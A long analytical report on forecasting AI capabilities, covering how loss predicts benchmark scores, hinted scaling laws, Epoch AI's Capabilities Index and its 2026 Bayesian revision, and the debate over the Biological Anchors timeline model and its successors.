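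Laws that relate compute to loss in pretraining, the initial training on text, also leave out what developers do afterward. Since September 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

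Loss still helps predict task scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies in which models with the same loss tended to get the same task scores, even when they differed in size or in the amount of training text. This pattern is the main reason to forecast in two steps.

### How an error in loss becomes an error in score

Let f(C) be the predicted loss at compute C, and g(L) the score that goes with loss L. The forecast is g(f(C)). If the loss is off by a small amount ΔL, and the score curve is itself off by Δg at that point, the error in the forecast is about

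g′(L)·ΔL + Δg

where g′(L) is the slope of the score curve. Scores can't go below 0 or above 100 percent, so the curve is usually S-shaped, and the same error in loss matters much more in the steep middle than at either end.

In the invented figures used earlier, the floor is 1.7 nats and the loss is 1.9 nats at 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a model with loss L scores 1/(1 + e^((L − 1.9)/0.02)) on some benchmark, and a forecaster knows this curve exactly but predicts a loss 0.02 nats too high, an error of about 1 percent.

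| Compute (FLOP) | True loss | True score | Forecast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 1.98 | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 10^24 | 1.90 | 50% | 27% |
| 10^25 | 1.84 | 95% | 87% |
| 10^26 | 1.80 | 99% | 98% |

At 10^24 FLOP, overestimating the loss by 1 percent, or about 0.02 nats, nearly halves the forecast score. But it has only a modest effect on the forecast of when models will reach a given score. The error is equivalent to misjudging compute by a factor of 1.9, which developers make up in less than five months if compute grows fivefold a year. If the score curve is known, it is therefore easier to forecast roughly when models will reach 50 percent than what one particular model will score.

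Forecasters rarely know the score curve this well. In the example, the true score at 10^22 FLOP is 0.005 percent, so a laboratory that had trained no larger models would see only zeros on a test of ordinary length. Curves centred on 1.9 and 1.8 nats would fit those zeros equally well. Models would reach 50 percent at 10^24 FLOP on the first curve and at 10^26 FLOP on the second, a difference of almost three years if compute grows fivefold a year.

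### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

Lourie's group checked how often task scores follow a simple curve at all. They took published results on 46 tasks from a 2024 study that had trained models on several collections of text. The tasks included well-known tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge. For each, they looked for a relation of the form

y = a·e^(cx) + b

where y is the task score and x measures how badly the model predicts a set of validation text, which is text kept out of training. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, fitted closely. On the other 28, scores got worse as models improved, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

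The 39 percent is the share of tasks with a good fit to existing models, not the share forecast successfully. The fit might fail at larger scales for some of the 18 tasks, and some of the other 28 might be predictable with a different formula, since the tasks with a sudden jump may follow an S-curve. But an S-curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat end, as the example above shows.

The choice of validation text also changed the results. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure loss on the same validation text, and there is no obvious one to pick. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, both sets of models followed the same curve when the validation text came from C4. When the validation text was code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models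 appeared much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, the RedPajama models appeared better when loss was measured on C4 and worse when it was measured on the code.

Even with the same validation text, the trend could depend on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared the 2024 results with a second study that shared 10 of the tasks, and found clearly different trends on three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first study, which offered fewer answer choices, but followed a clean curve in the second. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The trend was easier to see in the first study, where the range was wider. So at least some tasks appear unpredictable because there is too little data.

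A single developer can mostly avoid these problems by keeping the training data, validation text and test format fixed. A forecaster who compares several companies' models can't, and the companies rarely release their data, so the forecaster can't correct for the differences either.

### Forecasts tested on larger models

The best-known success is reported in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The company predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, and recorded that forecast before training finished. Both predictions were accurate, but the coding forecast covered only problems that the smaller models could sometimes solve, so it left out the flat lower end of the S-curve.

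Some researchers leave out loss and fit scores directly to training compute, as *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* did for modest extrapolations. This removes one source of error and the need to choose a validation text, but it still requires models that score above chance.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to use models that score near zero. They gave each model varying amounts of help with a benchmark's problems and measured how its score rose. One kind of help was the first part of a worked solution, and another was the whole solution with some of its words hidden. They also tried choosing each word of the answer by combining the model's preferences with those of a stronger "teacher" model that could see the solution. They then fitted one formula to all the results:

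score = max(F, a + (b − a)·σ(β₁x + β₂H + β₃))

Here x is the logarithm of the model's compute or size, H is the amount of help, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the standard S-curve. F is the score of models too weak to show any progress, and a and b are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. The formula adds help and scale, so more help has the same effect as a larger model. Results from weak models with a lot of help can therefore inform forecasts for strong models with none. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

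The most careful test used Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe on between 3×10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every Delphi model below 10^22 FLOP scored 2 percent or less, and the largest scored 25.9 percent. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the teacher method to models with at most 10^20 FLOP and predicted the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models without the teacher method gave a prediction 13 points too low, and the prediction was still 12 points too low when the fit included models of up to 10^22 FLOP.

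They also tested the two simpler kinds of help on Delphi and on four families of released models, averaging the two forecasts. The average predicted the largest model's score more accurately than the ordinary S-curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. In one comparison, the ordinary curve was based on only two small models and predicted a score near 100 percent for a model that scored 12 percent, while the average was off by 3 points. Across all the model families and benchmarks, hinting reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

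The size of that improvement partly reflects the choice of cases. The main comparisons leave out benchmarks on which every model in a family scored above zero, where an ordinary curve would have had more nonzero scores to fit. The ordinary curve also had only two adjustable constants, with its limits fixed at 0 and 100 percent. On Delphi, the two simpler methods were each badly wrong when extrapolated beyond ten times the fitted compute. Hiding words made the forecasts too low and showing the first part of the solution made them too high, so the errors cancelled and the average did well.

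The teacher method was more accurate, but it needed repeated runs. Van Adrichem's group trained extra copies of the smaller Delphi models from different random starting points and averaged their scores. This gave a mean error of 3.3 points over nine forecasts, compared with 10.2 using only the original run at each budget. Only one model at 10^23 FLOP is available to check the forecasts against, and Grok 4 used about 5,000 times that much compute.

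These results show that a forecaster can sometimes predict a benchmark score before any model makes visible progress on it. However, every kind of help given to the model requires a worked solution to each problem, so there is nothing to give as a hint for research that nobody has done or a job with no answer key.

### Why an index is smoother than a single benchmark

A model that narrowly fails a benchmark scores zero, the same as one that fails badly. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks also tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years, so no single one can show a long trend. If a forecaster combines benchmarks of many difficulties, scores on some of them are always rising quickly. Sudden jumps on individual tasks happen at different times, so together they look like steady progress.

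Averaging also reduces noise. If 40 benchmarks each have an independent error of 10 points, their average has an error of about 1.6 points. But errors often have a common cause, such as a new training method that raises most scores at once. If the correlation between errors is 0.25, the average is still off by about 5 points, and adding more benchmarks hardly helps. A smooth past trend in an average is therefore weak evidence that the average will be easy to forecast.

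A plain average would eventually reach its ceiling too. The ECI avoids this by estimating how difficult each benchmark is. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives its central formula:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(M − D)))

M is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. (Epoch writes C for capability, but this report uses C for compute.) A model scores 50 percent on average when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch can compare two models tested on different benchmarks by using other models tested on both.

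Scores rise much more steeply with ECI on some benchmarks than on others, so a good forecast of the index can still give a bad forecast of a particular benchmark. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, that is eleven months for ARC-AGI and two and a half years for WeirdML. A forecast of 150 for a model that turns out to be at 145 would overstate its ARC-AGI score by 24 percentage points and its WeirdML score by 10.

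The formula assumes that one number describes a model's capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, calls this assumption "over-simplified". The formula assumes nothing about compute or release dates, so any trend in the index over time comes from the benchmark data. The paper describes a projection of this trend as a naive forecast.

### The November 2026 revision

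In November 2026, Epoch changed how it estimates the ECI. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, say the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. It treats every capability, difficulty and steepness as uncertain and estimates them together. Each model's ECI is now the average of a probability distribution, with an interval that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. Each benchmark has its own noise level, which shrinks as scores approach 0 or 100 percent.

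Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the intervals describe positions relative to those two models. They are also calculated as if the S-curves were right and one number were enough to describe a model's capabilities, so they don't cover errors in either assumption.

The newest models are the hardest to place on the index because they have reached the ceiling on many benchmarks. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post, illustrates this with a simple version of the index. A model that scored 50 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, would have an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A model that scored 95 percent would have an ECI of 176, give or take 4. This fivefold increase in uncertainty assumes constant noise. Under Epoch's new rule for noise, the increase would be a little over twofold, but it would still affect the models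 that most influence a forecast.

Perfect scores cause a further problem because the S-curve predicts a score of 100 percent only for an infinitely capable model. Epoch AI therefore replaces such scores with 99.9 percent before fitting. Based on ARC-AGI alone, a score of 99.9 percent implies a capability about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99 percent would imply 44. A model's other scores and the allowance for noise lower the estimate, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the choice of replacement value still matters.

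### When one number is not enough

A model's estimated capability depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI counts. *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the benchmark difficulties from the general index but recalculates each model's capability from one subject at a time. In one example, a model with a general ECI of 155 performs on mathematics like a model with an ECI of 160, a difference of about four months at the recent rate of progress.

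*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four, which it labels fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. Models have passed every group of people in the comparison on scientific knowledge, though according to the post this may mostly measure recall. Human experts still lead on fluid intelligence, and models would pass the top groups in 2027 and 2028 if the trend continued in a straight line. But four of the analysis's ten runs settled on a different solution, which moves those dates by months to years. Four numbers describe the models better than one, but estimating more quantities from the same data makes the forecasts less stable.

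For very weak models, even the ranking can depend on the measure. Van Adrichem's group ranked seven models that scored between 1.7 and 3.0 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The ranking by average score was almost unrelated to the ranking by how often at least one of 50 attempts succeeded.

A high score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also doesn't show that a model can do a job. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI. A forecaster can extend the index's trend but would have to guess what ECI a model needs to replace an employee.

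### Whether every point is worth the same

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that no measure of AI capability has this property. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but one more correct answer on a test might reflect a tiny improvement or a huge one. Elo ratings, used in chess, have equal units of a kind, but they measure the chance of beating an opponent rather than the amount of skill behind it. Both the essay and Epoch compare the ECI to IQ.

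The objection is mathematically sound. Replacing M with any other quantity that always rises when M rises, and rewriting the formula to match, leaves every model's predicted score on every benchmark unchanged. Benchmark data therefore cannot distinguish between the two scales. The ECI has the units it does because Epoch chose this S-curve and assumed that every benchmark follows it, apart from differences in difficulty and steepness.

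Whether progress is linear therefore depends on the scale. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation held, a steady gain of 14 points a year on the ECI would be about a sevenfold increase in time horizon each year. Epoch's statement that the frontier has "advanced linearly" is true of the ECI, but it doesn't show that AI systems are improving by equal amounts in a sense that is independent of the scale.

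Much of a forecast can hold even if the capability scale changes. A new scale never changes which of two models is more capable, or the date when a model first reached a given level. The evidence of a speed-up in 2024 also partly holds. The slope of the ECI more than doubled when reasoning models arrived, and a new scale would have to stretch at just the right place to make the rate constant. Such a scale exists, but a forecaster would need a reason to prefer it.

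Extrapolation is more vulnerable, because a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another. Suppose the ECI rises by exactly 14 points a year for two years. Suppose also that, on a second scale, each ECI point counts for gradually more, reaching 1.2 times its starting value after two years and continuing to grow at the same rate. Progress on the second scale speeds up, but a straight line fits the two years to within half a point, less than the uncertainty about any single model's score. A forecaster could therefore reasonably extend a straight line on either scale.

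The two forecasts stay close at first. The ECI trend reaches a certain level one year after the data end, and the line on the second scale reaches the same level two months later. For the level the ECI trend reaches after three years, the delay is more than eight months. If a point at the end counted for twice as much as one at the start, the delay at three years would grow to about two years and seven months, though the bend in the past data would then be easier to see.

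So the choice of scale makes little difference to forecasts a year ahead but can make a large difference over longer periods. A forecaster can measure this difference by repeating the extrapolation on several scales that fit past data about equally well. The target must already have a place on the index, as a score on an existing benchmark does. For a target such as automating research, someone would first have to measure where on the index that ability lies.

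## Setting bounds with a wrong model: the Biological Anchors forecast

Biological Anchors compares the compute developers can afford with estimates of the compute behind human intelligence, so it doesn't have to place transformative AI on a capability scale. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, released the model in 2020 with a forum post called *Draft report on AI timelines*. The model's median date for transformative AI was about 2052. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the essayist Scott Alexander praises most of the model but concludes that this date is no longer plausible.

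The model's defenders, who had never claimed that it was accurate, argued that a model with large known errors can still show that an event is unlikely to happen after a certain date, as long as the errors make the forecast too late.

### How the model reaches a date

Cotra first asked how much compute developers would need to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so she made several guesses, called anchors. For the main ones, the forecaster estimates how much computation a human brain performs, then how much training a neural network of the same capacity would need, as Alexander explained in an earlier summary, *Biological Anchors* (2022).

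The compute needed to train the network depends on how far ahead it has to plan. Each attempt takes little compute if the network can learn from tasks that last seconds, but an enormous amount if it must finish a year-long project before finding out whether it succeeded. Cotra made separate estimates for planning horizons from seconds to years.

Cotra's most extreme anchor is the computation that all animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, which she estimated at about 10^41 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she spread 90 percent of her probability over the anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that they were all far too low.

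She then estimated what developers could afford. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025. After that, spending would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of GDP, and the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Together, these rates mean effective compute would grow about 2.5 times a year after 2025.

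In the simplest version of the model, effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year from a starting value C₀. Developers then reach a requirement of R FLOP after

log(R/C₀) / log g

years. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The table starts from there. Its first column of dates is close to Cotra's assumptions, and its last is close to the growth since 2020.

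| Requirement with 2020 methods | Growth of 2.5× a year | Growth of 3.6× a year | Growth of 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31 FLOP | 2040 | 2034 | 2028 |
| 10^35 FLOP | 2050 | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10^41 FLOP (evolution anchor) | 2065 | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's full model has faster growth before 2025 and slower growth once spending reaches its ceiling, so the 2050 in the middle row is near her median partly by coincidence. The table still shows which inputs matter. With growth of 2.5 times a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by two and a half years. Raising growth from 2.5 to 10.7 times a year makes the middle date about 18 years earlier.

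The full model gave a 10 percent probability of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

### Karnofsky's argument for a bound

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the Biological Anchors model but still used it to judge which dates would be surprising. He didn't think it could identify the most likely year, because it leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter. He contrasted it with climate models, which are meant to include every major influence on temperature.

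Karnofsky started from the premise that brute force would probably work. If developers could afford to give a network as large as the brain, or ten times larger, a huge number of attempts at the hardest tasks people do, they would get transformative AI. He didn't expect anyone to build it this way, but his argument required only that someone could.

He also assumed that developers would use a cheaper method if they found one. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes Cotra making the same point. On that assumption, the date when brute force becomes affordable is a late estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, much as the Direct Approach's compute threshold was meant to be an upper bound.

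That late date comes from the model. At its growth rates, developers could by 2060 afford almost the largest training run anyone might think necessary, and by 2100 as many operations as all animals in history have performed.

Besides compute, developers need training data, researchers, and environments in which an AI system can practise long tasks. The weakest part of the argument is Karnofsky's assumption that several decades and strong commercial incentives would probably be enough to supply them.

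He concluded that the probability of transformative AI was at least 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060, and two in three by 2100. He could sympathise with anyone who put the 2060 figure between 25 and 75 percent, but found it hard to see how the evidence could support a figure outside that range.

### Whether the errors point the right way

A forecaster who wants a latest plausible date must know the direction of each error, but not its size. Every error must make the model's date later than the true one, or the errors that make it earlier must be small by comparison. Bounding appeals to people with a bad model because it is often easier to tell that an estimate is too high than to tell by how much.

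In the formula above, overestimating R or underestimating g makes the date too late, which does not invalidate the bound. Underestimating R, overestimating g, or leaving a requirement out of the model can invalidate it.

| What might happen | True date compared with the model's | Does the bound hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a cheaper method | Earlier | Yes |
| Algorithms improve faster than assumed | Earlier | Yes |
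| Brute-force training doesn't work | Later | No |
| Data or training environments run short | Later | No |
| Spending or chip improvement stalls | Later | No |

By Cotra's own account, the model didn't fully meet this condition. She wrote that her probabilities should be too low if brute force was possible and she had correctly estimated how much compute it would take. But after considering other sources of error, she found it "fairly unclear" whether they were too low, and she recommended treating the model's output as a rough central estimate. She expected the model to overestimate the probability of transformative AI in the near term, because data, testing or regulation would hold developers back even if they had the compute. By around 2075, she expected it to underestimate the probability, because someone would probably have found a different route.

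The case for a bound is therefore much better for 2100 than for the 2050s, when shortages other than compute might still matter. Karnofsky weakened it further by lowering his 2060 probability to 50 percent. He would normally give a 60 to 65 percent chance to an event whose absence would mildly surprise him, but he thought claims about transformative AI carried a burden of proof. This adjustment is reasonable for a best guess, but the result mixes errors in both directions, so nobody can use it as a bound.

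Even the evolution anchor, seemingly the safest upper limit, has errors in both directions. It counts only operations in nervous systems, and also simulating the environments in which animals evolved might take many orders of magnitude more compute. In the other direction, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* derives limits of 2×10^40 and 6×10^40 FLOP from the energy available to animals and their brains, slightly below Cotra's figure. A third limit in the same post, based on the minimum energy that any computation needs, is four to six orders of magnitude higher than the other two.

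Karnofsky made the narrower claim about this anchor that people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. This claim is easy to accept, but it gives an upper limit only if evolution's computation includes everything people would have to reproduce.

Which direction of error is safer also depends on the decision. Assuming slow progress in algorithms is cautious when arguing that transformative AI will probably arrive this century, but risky when deciding how soon to prepare for it. A reader of Karnofsky's reply similarly argued that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to wait. The distinction mattered in practice because people also used the model's median as a central estimate. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter with some inside knowledge agrees that Open Philanthropy's view around 2020 amounted to a median of about 30 years.

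### Yudkowsky's case for discarding the model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk since the early 2000s, attacked the method itself in a 2021 essay. He argued that AI developers would use computation so differently from brains or evolution that the amount used by either had no bearing on the amount AI would need. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

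Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if the evidence for it resembled the evidence for compute. AI systems would have to improve steadily as they used more power, and show insect-like abilities when they used about as much power as an insect. There would also have to be no better measure. He thought compute roughly met these conditions and power didn't.

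Yudkowsky also expected researchers to discover a new approach to AI well before the 2050s. This is a good objection to the median, but it supports the bound, since a method that needs less compute would bring the date forward. Karnofsky found only one passage in the essay that would undermine the bound, where Yudkowsky doubted that brute force would work at all and suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the GPT design probably would work. Alexander judges that the scaling laws have mostly held since then, which counts against an early stall but doesn't show that the same methods will reach transformative AI.

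Yudkowsky's broadest objection was that Cotra should have responded to her uncertainty by abandoning the calculation, since wider error bars don't help if the numbers have no connection to the answer. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) develops this by comparing the model with a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses to get an approximate answer. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of 2^√5, or a little under five. But if even one guess has no connection to reality, the product can be wrong by any amount.

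The essay's main evidence is that nematodes, which are tiny worms, account for more than 90 percent of the computation in the evolution anchor. Their nervous systems had little to do with how human intelligence evolved, so the essay treats the figure as a sign that Cotra's method for producing anchors went wrong.

Alexander replies that the extreme anchors hardly matter because they roughly balance, and that a forecaster who keeps only the brain anchor with a planning horizon of hours to days gets almost the same date. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence* answers with the example of an economist whose growth forecast gives a 10 percent chance to the Second Coming and another 10 percent to a gift of alien technology. The two might balance, but a prime minister would still distrust the rest of the forecast.

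That is a fair reply to Alexander, because two bad guesses that balance each other don't make a third guess credible. But it doesn't follow that Cotra should have discarded the model. A commenter on the essay describes a business case in which discarding the number was clearly right. In 2015 the commenter had to forecast the size of the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts. Reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart, so the commenter published no figure and instead described several possible developments and how to respond to each.

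In Biological Anchors, a thousandfold error in the compute requirement moves the forecast date by about seven and a half years if effective compute grows 2.5 times a year, and by about three years if it grows 10.7 times a year. Exponential growth makes the date much less sensitive to the anchors than the objection implies, whereas an error that large would make a forecast of market size useless. The argument for discarding the model is stronger if brute force might fail at every scale. If it does fail, no amount of compute is enough, and the error in the date has no limit.

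Yudkowsky also suspected that the model left enough room to reach whatever date felt right. He cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always place human-level AI 30 years ahead, which is almost exactly where Cotra's median fell. Karnofsky disputed that past forecasts fit the rule closely. He also thought that the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010–2020 would look impressive if transformative AI arrived within a few decades of those dates. Yudkowsky's suspicion is hard to test, but it matters for setting bounds, because if a forecaster unconsciously adjusts the inputs until the date seems reasonable, there is no way to know which direction the errors take.

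### One or two inputs that decided the date

The blogger Nostalgebraist accepted more of the model's structure but argued that very little of its content affected the result. According to Alexander, Nostalgebraist described the model as an elaborate wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law, the long-run fall in the price of computing, would continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, developers will eventually be able to afford any compute requirement, however absurd. He added that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers.

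Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date from them. He is right that a model can depend on an assumption and still be informative. But a forecaster should look hardest at the assumptions that most affect the answer, and the table above shows that the growth rate affects the date far more than the choice among neighbouring anchors. Alexander concedes the general point. Nostalgebraist chose the wrong input as his main example, but another that he mentioned in passing turned out to be decisive.

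Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the related criticism that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used a probability distribution for the compute requirement but single values for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a forecaster using the simplified model gives a 25 percent chance to growth of 10.7 times a year. At that rate, developers reach the middle requirement by 2032, so the chance of transformative AI by then is about 50 percent. If the chance is otherwise about 10 percent, the combined probability is 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10, or 20 percent. Allowing for faster growth therefore doubles the probability of transformative AI by 2032, even though Cotra's rate remains the most likely one.

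### How the inputs compare with growth since 2020

In the retrospective, Alexander concludes that effective compute has grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, while Cotra expected 3.6. The 10.7 figure combines 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute with a threefold annual gain from better algorithms. Cotra had assumed algorithms would improve by only about 30 percent a year. Alexander therefore attributes most of the error to underestimating algorithmic progress, and says Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute.

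His comparison draws on a 2025 update of a successor model that Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published in 2023. Davidson's model keeps the idea of a compute requirement but lets AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Alexander gives its median as 2043. John Crox later replaced some of the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements, and his figures differ from Alexander's. In Crox's update, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original interactive model.

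The figures 10.7 and 12 differ because Crox used growth of four to five times a year in physical compute instead of 3.6. Both include a threefold gain from algorithms. Measurements of recent growth vary by this much depending on which models and years an analyst includes, and the difference would move a date in the early 2030s by only about half a year.

The gap between 3.6 and 2.5 matters more. Alexander uses 3.6 first for the observed growth in physical compute and later for the total growth that Cotra and Davidson expected. The second use doesn't match their long-run assumptions. In Davidson's settings, spending on chips grows 19 percent a year relative to the world economy, the share of chips used for training grows 55 percent, and the world economy grows 3 percent. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 1.9 times a year. Better algorithms add about 24 percent, and slow hardware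 improvements bring the total to about 2.5. Cotra's rates after 2025 give about the same figure.

Using 2.5 instead of 3.6 reduces the share of the error that comes from algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, the low estimate of algorithmic progress explains about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, but only a little over half of the gap between 2.5 and 12. In the original version of Davidson's model, growth in physical compute was also too low, by a factor of two or more each year.

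### Why the estimate for algorithms was too low

Cotra had warned readers about the worst input, algorithmic progress. She wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They took six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The newest needed about 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months.

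That rate equals a gain of about 68 percent a year. Cotra lowered it to about 30 percent for three reasons. Researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on transformative AI, which doesn't exist yet. Progress on transformative AI might also require separate advances in several abilities, such as vision and movement. And the only other systematic study she knew of implied slightly slower progress, according to a researcher familiar with it. She said others might reasonably raise the rate instead.

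On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about 30 percent of the difference between her rate and a threefold annual gain. The other 70 percent comes from the study's figure, so her estimate would have been much too low even without the adjustment.

The adjustment was still sound for setting a bound. Slower algorithmic progress makes the date later, so a forecaster looking for a latest plausible date should prefer the lower rate. But it was a mistake for a median, and once people read 2052 as the median, the model's known conservatism biased the forecast toward later dates.

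### What produces a date of about 2030

According to Alexander, Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030. According to the update, Crox also lowered the effective compute needed for full automation of the economy from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP, a factor of 5,000. Epoch's growth rates alone moved the date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034, the lower compute requirement alone moved it to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028.

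The lower requirement starts from Crox's estimate that AI systems available in late 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research and development tasks, with effective compute of about 10^27 FLOP. Crox extrapolated from there using Davidson's model, which assumes that going from 1 percent to full automation takes six more orders of magnitude of effective compute. Crox admitted that the share of tasks was hard to measure and thought anything between 1 and 10 percent was possible.

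He then built three scenarios with different requirements and growth rates. Full automation arrived in 2026 in the fastest, 2027 or 2028 in the central one, and 2035 in the slowest, and he summarised the results as about 2030. This date depended on the correction to one badly estimated input, a new guess about how much work current systems can do, and some assumptions about how soon growth will slow.

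The date is also still a forecast. Alexander notes that it matches current opinion, but agreement among forecasters isn't evidence that they are right, particularly when they use the same data from Epoch. So far, people can check only growth in compute and, less exactly, progress in algorithms. Those measurements show that the original inputs were too low, but not how much compute transformative AI needs. Its arrival in 2030 would also be possible under the original model, which gave about a 10 percent chance of it by 2031.

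Training compute may not capture some recent progress. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence* cites an Epoch estimate that GPT-5 used about 5×10^25 FLOP, only two or three times as much as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The essay attributes much of the recent speed-up to the compute that reasoning models use while answering, which it sees as the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. A commenter replies that the technique produced about two years of progress with very little extra compute, but that the compute it needs rises quickly and limits further gains. Alexander also thinks the change was too small to explain the model's error. He is probably right for a forecast spanning twelve orders of magnitude, but two years of progress matters when forecasting only a few years ahead.

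### Why a single rate for algorithms has the wrong form

Cotra's model and its successors assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. That assumption may be wrong, and replacing 30 percent a year with a threefold annual gain corrects only the rate of improvement.

Suppose the reducible loss of an old method is K₁/C^γ₁ and that of a new one is K₂/C^γ₂, where C is training compute. To match the new method at compute C, a developer using the old one needs

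C_old = (K₁/K₂)^(1/γ₁) × C^(γ₂/γ₁)

so the saving, C_old/C, is proportional to C^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1). If the two exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If the new method has an exponent of 0.15 and the old one 0.12, the saving grows as C^0.25. Two methods that perform equally well at 10^18 FLOP then differ by a factor of 10 at 10^22 FLOP and a factor of 100 at 10^26.

The AlexNet study would miss most of such a gain because it held performance at the 2012 level, and so compared algorithms at smaller and smaller amounts of compute as they improved. Alexander similarly explains that estimates of algorithmic progress differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

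In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this dependence on scale in language models. Previous research had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but when Gundlach's group tested the main innovations on small models, the innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The group attributed most of the gains it could explain to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. Cotra's rate of 30 percent a year compounds to about an 18-fold gain over the same eleven years, which is much closer to the gains on small models than to those at the frontier.

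Estimates based on published models can also confuse gains from algorithms with gains from compute. If the developers with the best algorithms also train the largest models, compute gets credit for some of the gain from algorithms. If developers with worse algorithms compensate with more compute, the error goes the other way. Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also distinguishes progress in the most efficient methods available from the fall in the compute needed to match the most capable models. He argued that one very high estimate came mostly from including Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, which are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. He later conceded that one of his claims in the exchange was wrong, but the two quantities are different and a forecaster has to choose between them.

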